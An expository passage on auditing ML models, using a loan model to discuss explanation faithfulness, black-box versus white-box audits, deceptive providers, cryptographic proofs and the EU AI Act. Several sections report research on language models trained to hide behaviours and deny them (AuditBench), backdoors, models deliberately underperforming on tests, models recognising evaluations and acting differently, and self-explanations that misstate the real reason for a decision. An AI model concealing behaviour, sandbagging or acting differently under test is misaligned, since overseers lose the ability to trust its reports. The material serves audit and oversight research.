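An explanation can also change without any retraining. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict income from census data. Without changing the model, he replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. He then compared the SHAP and LIME explanations for 120 people before and after the replacement.

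LIME reports an $R^2$ score, which measures how well its linear model reproduces the original model's outputs near the case being explained. The median $R^2$ was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 with every set of age bands. But with three bands of equal width, LIME's coefficient for age typically changed about three times as much as when Patel reran LIME with a new random seed. $R^2$ stayed nearly the same because two different linear models can fit equally well.

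The reruns also show that a tester could easily exaggerate this effect. In four of the six versions, LIME's coefficient moved no further than it did between reruns. In all six, SHAP's value for age moved 2.4 to 59 times as far as it did between reruns, but these factors are large partly because SHAP varied little between reruns. The typical movement was between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points of predicted probability. The ranking of features barely changed, and the three most important ones usually stayed the same.

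Checking the model's decisions would not have revealed the change in the explanations either. For between 45% and 94% of people, SHAP's value for age changed by more than random variation could plausibly explain, although their predicted class stayed the same. At most 5.8% of people changed class. The change in the explanations was not necessarily an error, because the model was receiving different ages. Patel proves that SHAP's result is exactly what it would give for the original model and people with those rounded ages.

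A lender can easily use Patel's control. Before concluding that two applicants have different explanations, or that an update changed an explanation, the lender should rerun the explainer several times on one unchanged application and see how much the values vary.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

The lender's language model can explain its own decisions in plain words. It might write that it refused an applicant because debts take up 42% of their income. The model could have written this because it sounds like a good reason, regardless of what determined the decision. But if the explanation is accurate, a lower debt ratio should make approval more likely, and this can be tested.

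Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure. They ask whether reading an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. For the lender's model, the procedure would be:

1. The model decides an application and explains its decision.
2. The tester chooses a similar application that differs in one or two facts.
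3. A second language model, the predictor, sees both applications and the first decision. It predicts the decision on the second application, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The lender's model decides the second application, and the tester checks both predictions.

The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement:

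$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, which means the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 also gives 0.30, so a tester should report both accuracies along with the gain. When the predictor is right 98% of the time, a rise of one percentage point gives a gain of 0.50, so small random differences can change the result a lot.

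Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the cases were real records, so the test largely avoids the strange inputs that weaken deletion tests. With five predictors, the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

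Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

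Random variation in the models' answers accounts for part of the shortfall. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 78%, but the actual gain was 36%.

A high gain does not show that the model has reported its own reasoning, because any sensible account of why debts matter could help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations raised NSG by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the replacements did. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. They interpret the difference as evidence of self-knowledge. If so, self-knowledge accounts for only about a tenth of the gain, and the rest can be achieved with explanations from another model that sees only the question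 and the answer.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to classify a text, then to edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change. They gave the edited text back to the model in a fresh prompt and counted how often the answer changed. On film reviews, the average success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

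Mayne and colleagues also saw improvement with size among small models, but no clear trend among commercial ones. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues tested no commercial models and none with more than 72 billion parameters.

The flip rate can overstate faithfulness. In an example from the study's prompts, a model turns a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" into one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. Nearly any classifier would change its answer after such an edit, so a successful edit may show that the model can write a positive review but reveal little about which words drove its first answer. A failed edit is more informative because it shows that the model mispredicted its own behaviour.

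Prompts can also make explanations look better than they are. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to list the decisive words before editing, the edits usually became smaller and matched the words that human annotators had marked more closely. But the flip rate rose in only 11 of 20 comparisons with the plain prompt and fell in the other nine, including all six for the three largest Qwen models. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 94% to 83% on film reviews.

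*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) ranked models' explanations with two faithfulness measures and found that the rankings can differ substantially. The lender can avoid relying on either measure by testing the specific reason it wants to give an applicant. If that reason is a debt ratio of 42%, the lender can resubmit the application with lower debts, repeating each test because the model's answers vary. It can then withhold the reason if the model keeps rejecting the application at every plausible ratio.

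## What does a passed black-box audit prove?

A passed black-box audit shows that the answers the auditor received met the stated criterion. To conclude that the model treats people acceptably in general, one also has to assume that the auditor asked enough of the right questions and that ordinary users get the same answers as the auditor. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. The assumption that users get the same answers is also in doubt whenever the provider has something to gain from passing.

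### The dispute about access

Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Casper and colleagues list five limits of such audits. The auditor Cathy O'Neil answered each point on her blog, mathbabe.

| Limit described by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors choose them by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
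| Auditors cannot study parts of a system separately, such as a filter on its outputs | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, because a model can pass simple discrimination tests while its reasoning is biased | The reasoning does not matter if the model consistently passes a battery of tests |
| Explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
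| Audits give little help with repairs | True, but an auditor who is also paid for repairs has a conflict of interest |

On the second, fourth and fifth rows, O'Neil accepts the facts but disagrees about what an audit is for. She wants an audit to establish whether a group of people is being harmed. Casper and colleagues also want it to trace the harm to a cause, help the developer fix it and support explanations to the people affected. For the loan model, O'Neil could stop at the 12.5-point gap in approval rates, while Casper and colleagues would also investigate whether postcodes produce it.

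The first row shows a disagreement about facts. Historical records are good evidence about a credit model that has already decided thousands of similar cases. A new model has no such records, and old records are weak evidence about a new use. Even 2,000 past decisions without a particular failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.15%. Some failures would almost never appear in ordinary records. Casper and colleagues mention backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and a loan applicant is unlikely to type one by accident.

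The third row mixes the two kinds of disagreement. A model's reasoning may be irrelevant to a discrimination audit if the model treats people well under every condition that matters, but an auditor has only seen it pass under some of them. A loan model that relies on postcodes could pass while the two groups live in similar areas, then fail when the lender opens in a more segregated city. In a comment under her post, O'Neil says that even a system people think they understand needs constant monitoring "because things change in weird ways".

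### What deeper access adds

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients show how the output responds to a small change in each input, so an auditor can use them to find weak spots instead of relying on trial and error. An auditor who can train a language model further can also check whether it still has harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for the pattern, but one with white-box access can train a classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may not be retaining that information, which would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of harmless conversations.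 However, a better classifier might succeed. Even then, the auditor would know only that the information is present and would still have to find out whether the model uses it.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The earlier bound from 300 random tests also depends on such assumptions. Fully understanding a model's computations could rule out some failures directly, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

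Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide what to test. If a developer's documents show that an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, the auditor knows which biases to look for. For the loan model, the documents might show that the developer trained it only on approved applicants, which the auditor would be unlikely to discover by querying the model.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make a similar argument about general-purpose models. Such a model can behave very differently across applications, but they argue that its internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of the application. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let an auditor run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, though designing one that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

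### Tests with planted flaws

One way to study the factual dispute is to plant flaws in models and see whether an auditor finds them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke outcomes and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. The subgroup flaw lowered a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times through a tool that returned only predictions.

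It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. This supports O'Neil's view that queries can reveal a lot, at least for models with 25 inputs. But the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. The study doesn't show what an auditor would find without that hint.

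Many of the reported problems were also false or trivial. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 matched nothing the researchers could find. Even on models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. An auditor should therefore verify each reported problem with further queries before failing a model.

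GPT-6 Astra described two neural networks almost as well without their weights as with them. Its descriptions explained 94.7% of the variation in the networks' outputs without the weights and 95.1% with them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't show whether access to the weights helps to find one.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared levels of access on a harder task. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which had another model write many passages for the trained model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

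The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points on versions trained more strongly against confession. An auditor with white-box access can still send every query a black-box auditor can, so these results are not evidence that access is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator followed false leads from noisy tools, and a more capable investigator might use the tools better.

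Their results don't settle the dispute in O'Neil's favour either. On the hardest versions, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The best black-box tools also need an interface that lets the tester bypass the usual chat format, which a public product may not offer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

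### When the provider has a reason to look good

In both experiments the auditor received the model's real answers, but an outside auditor usually has to trust the provider to supply them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find in its public ad library, without fixing the wider problem.

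A fairness verdict covers the answers on the audit set, meaning the inputs the auditor submitted, and a few changed answers can reverse it. Let $d$ be the demographic parity gap on the audit set, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap the auditor accepts and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of altered answers needed to turn a fail into a pass is at least

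$$m=\big\lceil(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}\big\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The size of the smaller group sets this minimum because one altered answer there moves the approval rate most. In a balanced audit set of 400, each group has 200 members, and two altered answers can hide an excess of 0.01.

Suppose the auditor of the loan model accepts a gap of up to 0.10. The real gap is 0.125 and group B has 400 applicants, so $m=0.025\times400=10$. Altering 10 of the 2,000 answers would be enough for the model to pass.

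The auditor can include checks, which are applications whose genuine decisions the auditor already knows, perhaps from submitting them earlier as an ordinary customer. Any mismatch is then evidence of manipulation. With $n$ queries, $m$ altered answers, $k$ checks and a probability $q$ that the provider cannot tell a given check from the other queries,

$$P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

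If the provider cannot recognise any of the checks, 100 checks will catch at least one of the ten altered answers with probability $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. If it recognises half, the probability drops to 22%. Reaching 95% would take about 600 unrecognisable checks, so the auditor would need independent answers for nearly a third of the audit set.

The formula assumes that a check is as likely to be altered as any other query. If the altered answers were all in group B, an auditor who placed all 100 checks there would catch at least one about 92% of the time. For the lender's language model, random variation might also cause a mismatch, so the auditor would have to repeat the query before concluding that an answer was altered.

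Explanations are no safer than decisions, because a provider can make post-hoc explanations misleading too.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues' own defence stops the provider from learning which answers count. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. Applied to the loan model, it would work as follows:

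1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 20,000 applications, of which 4,000 are from group B.
2. The provider runs the model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that would expose any later change to the stored answers.
3. The auditor picks 2,000 of the applications at random as the audit set. To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list that contains a 1 at the wanted position and 0 everywhere else.
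4. The provider multiplies each stored answer by the matching entry in the list and adds up the results. The encryption allows this arithmetic but keeps the provider from reading the list or the total.
5. The auditor decrypts the total, which equals the wanted answer, and calculates the gap once all 2,000 answers are in.

For example, if the four stored answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the list is 0, 0, 1, 0, the total is 1, which is the third answer. The actual system arranges the answers in a table to shorten the lists. A lookup in a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

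A provider that wants to pass reliably must now make the gap acceptable across all 20,000 answers, with a margin, because a random audit set can show a larger gap than the whole candidate set. By a normal approximation, the provider would have to alter about 270 answers to pass 95% of the time. That is 1.4% of the candidate set, compared with 0.5% of the audit set before, so 100 unrecognisable checks would now detect the manipulation about 75% of the time instead of 39%. A drawback of random selection for the auditor is that this model would pass about 17% of such audits by luck, with no altered answers.

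Godinot and colleagues simulated the method on three datasets, with a provider that hid half of its gap and failed to recognise 80% of the checks. With 50 checks, hiding the audit set raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, and from 20% to 36% for gender in credit-card data. In a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up only 8%, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

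These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In all seven settings, the counts of altered answers are for a provider that eliminates the gap across the whole candidate set, because the safety margin in the researchers' theorem was larger than the accepted gap. A provider willing to risk failing the audit would alter fewer answers and be harder to catch. The method also protects only the applications in the candidate set. If the lender's real applicants don't resemble that set, a pass is little evidence of how the lender treats them.

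### Knowledge the provider does not have

An auditor can also judge whether the answers are plausible. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a private dataset with correct outcomes. The auditor checks that the gap is acceptable and that the answers match the outcomes about as often as an honest model's would.

The loan model makes 480 errors on its 2,000 applicants. Suppose the auditor knows who would repay and treats more than 500 errors as suspicious. To remove the gap, the provider would have to report 50 more approvals in group B. If those 50 applicants were typical of the ones refused in that group, 10 would repay and 40 would default. The number of errors would rise to 510, and the auditor would notice. Reducing the gap to 0.10 would take only ten extra approvals and raise the number of errors to 486, so the method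 can miss a small manipulation.

The auditor must keep this knowledge secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows exactly which answers would look plausible can always choose some that also look fair. A public credit dataset would therefore not protect the auditor from a provider that knows the auditor is using it.

In their experiments, providers could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit set to as many as 5,000 queries, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero in only one of four settings, where the model had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Models normally make few mistakes on an easy task like this, so altered answers stand out, but on a hard task they are difficult to distinguish from ordinary errors. Predicting repayment is a hard task, and a real auditor would also not know whether refused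 applicants would have repaid.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider could publish a digest of the loan model's weights, then prove that the model with this digest has a gap below 0.10 on an agreed set of applications. The auditor would verify the proof without seeing the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes proofs of this kind for accuracy and fairness, but as its title suggests, a certificate can fail in practice if its assumptions don't hold.

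Proving every decision on a dataset can take a lot of computation. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating a bound on unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without using a particular dataset. The bounds are specific to logistic regression and deep neural networks, so the method is not model-agnostic, even though the auditor needs no access to the weights.

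Such a proof applies only to the model that the digest identifies. Applicants benefit only if the same model is used to decide their applications, and showing this requires further evidence. Godinot and colleagues mention a newer type of certificate that verifies fairness on the data a model receives after deployment. They add that cryptographic proofs generally need the provider's active cooperation. Secure hardware is another option, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

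### After the audit

Even if every answer in an audit is genuine, the provider can replace the model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a one-off audit leaves open. They imagine a company that must keep its decisions on the audited cases but can change any others, and that wants to make the gap as wide as possible. Let $B$ be the number of audited cases, $N$ the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the company can increase the gap by at least

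$$\max\left(\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right)$$

In the loan data, reversing any of group A's 600 refusals or group B's 200 approvals would widen the gap, so $N=800$. If the auditor picks the best possible 400 cases to audit, the gap could still grow by $400/1{,}600=0.25$, from 12.5 to 37.5 points. A random 400 would cover only about 160 of the 800 decisions, and the gap could grow by about 70 points.

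Real models leave much less room than this, because changing one decision usually changes similar ones. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression that still matched the audited COMPAS cases, they found little room for change once the auditor had checked about 50. A lender also has no obvious reason to want the widest possible gap. The bound is best read as a limit on what the audit alone can certify, since any stronger conclusion relies on assumptions about the model or the company.

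Repeated checks reduce reliance on those assumptions. The lender could resubmit a few hundred old applications every month to see whether any decisions have changed, and add new applications that the provider has not seen. Verma et al. and Garcia Bourrée et al. both list continued auditing as future work.

If the lender uses a language model through an interface, it may also want to know whether it is still getting the model it pays for. *KBF* (2026) compares black-box methods that identify a model from its answers. One method uses the fact that a model asked for a random number gives some numbers more often than others. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone has swapped the model, however. In one study that *KBF* cites, the answers from 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model differed more than answers from different models did.

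Frequent audits need many realistic applications, which a single auditor may not have. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes how several auditors can combine their results without sharing applications. Each auditor queries the model with its own applications over several rounds and passes on only the number of applications and favourable decisions in each group. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between groups as a single audit of all the applications.

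This creates a new risk, because some auditors may be working for the provider. When each auditor reported only once, two dishonest auditors out of 22 could make a model with a gap of 23 points appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore compare each auditor's reports with their earlier ones and give less weight to inconsistent ones. In their experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair models remained difficult to judge, since a small error can change the verdict. The method assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary use.

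### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, even if the provider is honest, because some models show signs of recognising an evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

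The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. More obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution, so this difference doesn't show that the suspicion caused the caution. In another episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

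*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as those that did not. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Running the lender's language model on real incoming applications, before its output affects any decisions, would give it fewer clues that it is being tested than artificial cases would.

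## What do laws and standards ask of a tested model?

So far the tester has chosen both the measure and the pass mark. A lender in the European Union also has to consider the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own loan model is both. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs as examples.

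### Five duties and what queries can show

The table sets out five duties for high-risk systems and what a black-box test contributes to each.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a black-box test can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file on design, data, testing and performance | Error rates, flip rates and gaps between groups | The reasons for design choices, the origin of the training data |
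| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations | Accuracy by group, conditions that lower it | The intended purpose, which the provider decides |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People who can interpret, override and stop the system | Kinds of application on which the model is often wrong | Whether staff notice the errors and act |
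| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | An appropriate level throughout the system's life | Measured levels for stated inputs on a stated date | Future levels, protection of the training data against tampering |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Inputs that would have changed the model's output | How staff used that output |

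Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The loan tester's 3% flip rate and 12.5-point approval gap would belong there. But the documentation must also explain what the developer designed the system to optimise and why, which a tester cannot learn by querying the model.

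Article 14 concerns people as well as models, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The loan model is wrong about 24% of applicants, so a loan officer who accepts every recommendation provides no real oversight. To test for this, the lender could show officers a mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of the wrong ones they overrule. This test also needs only inputs and outputs, but it evaluates the whole procedure, including the officers.

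Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. A SHAP value or a counterfactual can help explain the main elements of the decision. In a loan decision, it does not show whether an officer reviewed the case or just passed on the model's output, so the lender has to add that from its own records.

EU data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does roughly this, and a lender can find one using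 only queries to the model.

### "Appropriate" levels instead of pass marks

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, maximum flip rate or maximum gap between groups. *Article 15*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and leaves the measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is to encourage. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, but this well-known threshold does not measure how well the model performs.

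The loan tester's limit of 2% flipped decisions is therefore a choice that the provider would have to justify. With a limit of 5%, the same model would pass with its 3% flip rate. An authority could object that 5% is too lenient for loans, but the Act sets no number that it could cite.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves. Of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to assess them.

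### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 11 to 15 are not yet in application. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

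The regulation's recitals blame the delay on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Lexaris' copy of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists Article 86 in a later part called "Remedies", so read literally, the article has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. An applicant refused a loan in early 2027 might therefore have to argue in court that the right already exists.

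Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a loan model in November 2027 could keep selling unchanged copies for years. Neither the article nor its recital mentions retraining on new data, which is probably the most common change to a loan model.

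### How harmonised standards fill the gap

A harmonised standard turns a general requirement into procedures that a provider can follow. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard, which takes legal effect when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Providers can choose another route, but must then show compliance without that presumption.

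The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight. EN 18286, on quality management, was finished first. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that wrote it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

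EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, and little of it concerns the quality of any one model. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires, among other things, written testing procedures and a schedule for them. A provider could run the flip test every month, file every signed report and satisfy this part of the Act even if the model still changes 3% of decisions. Article 15 governs whether 3% is acceptable, and EN 18286 does not settle that question.

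A vendor may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found this standard not fully aligned with the Act and that it is therefore not part of EU harmonisation. The certificate may be evidence of good management, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

The standards that matter most for testing are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. prEN 18283 covers bias, and prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. They may specify which measures a provider should report and how to choose a limit. They are less likely to set the limit itself, because a standard that applies to loan models and medical scanners can hardly set one flip rate for both.

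### ISO/IEC 24029 and the limits of black-box evidence

An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, already describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, divides the methods into three groups:

- **Statistical methods** measure performance on a set of test cases, as a corruption test does.
- **Empirical methods** rely on trials and on people's judgement of how the system behaves in use.
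- **Formal methods** prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region.

A black-box tester can use statistical and empirical methods. The second part of the series, from 2023, covers formal methods, which normally need the network's weights. Suppose the lender wants proof that no income within 1% of the stated figure would change the decision on an application. A formal tool would analyse the network over that whole range, whereas a black-box tester can only try many values within it. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee using queries, but only for the smoothed model.

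The series does not set a pass mark either, so the provider has to choose the property, the region and the share of applicants for whom the proof must succeed.

### Who writes the standards

Private organisations write the harmonised standards that will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the European Commission's reply, the group wanted the technical committees to publish their minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests among the people who write the standards.

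As part of the inquiry, Anjinho (2026), the Ombudswoman, asked the Commission in an April letter whether it has legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies. The letter refers to a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. That judgment concerned finished standards, while the complaint was about the discussions that produce them.

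In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. Some consumer representatives already take part. Experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

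Her suggestions matter to testers because a limit is hard to apply sensibly without knowing the reasons for it. If a standard recommended a robustness test for credit models, a lender would want to know which kinds of error the committee had in mind and which alternatives it rejected.

### Can a score measure legal compliance?

With so few standards in place, researchers have tried to connect the Act directly to testing methods. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against Article 86, Articles 13 and 14, and Article 11 with its annex. They started from 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods that at least ten surveys cited.

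Their procedure has four steps:

1. A legal expert on the team translated each provision into properties that an explanation should have, and marked each as mandatory, preferable, partial or not required. For Article 86, the explanation should name only inputs that matter, miss none that matter, stay stable and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is partly required.
2. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then reviewed the literature and changed all of them.
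3. They excluded methods that do not fit the provision. A partial dependence curve describes a model as a whole, so it cannot explain one person's refusal under Article 86.
4. They combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

The required properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For method $a$ and category $p$, the category score is a weighted average of its ratings $r_s(a)$, divided by 5:

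$$w_p(a)=\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\, r_s(a)/5}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The final score is the plain average of the category scores. Anchors, for example, has a rating of 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score under Article 86 is therefore $(0.2+0.5\times0.6)/1.5=0.33$.

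The same calculation gives these results for five of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract if-then rules from a model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

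SHAP also comes first for the other provisions, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11.

Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking of the methods did not change. But they did not vary the 1-to-5 ratings, which matter more. If DiCE's stability rating were 2 instead of 1, its score would rise to 0.71, overtaking Anchors. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

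Those two ratings are open to doubt. Sovrano and colleagues gave them to exact SHAP values and note that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. Even exact values depend on what replaces an absent input. In the earlier example of a model that ignores debt ratio, SHAP with a conditional distribution still gave debt ratio a value of 0.12, a false positive that a rating of 5 is supposed to rule out.

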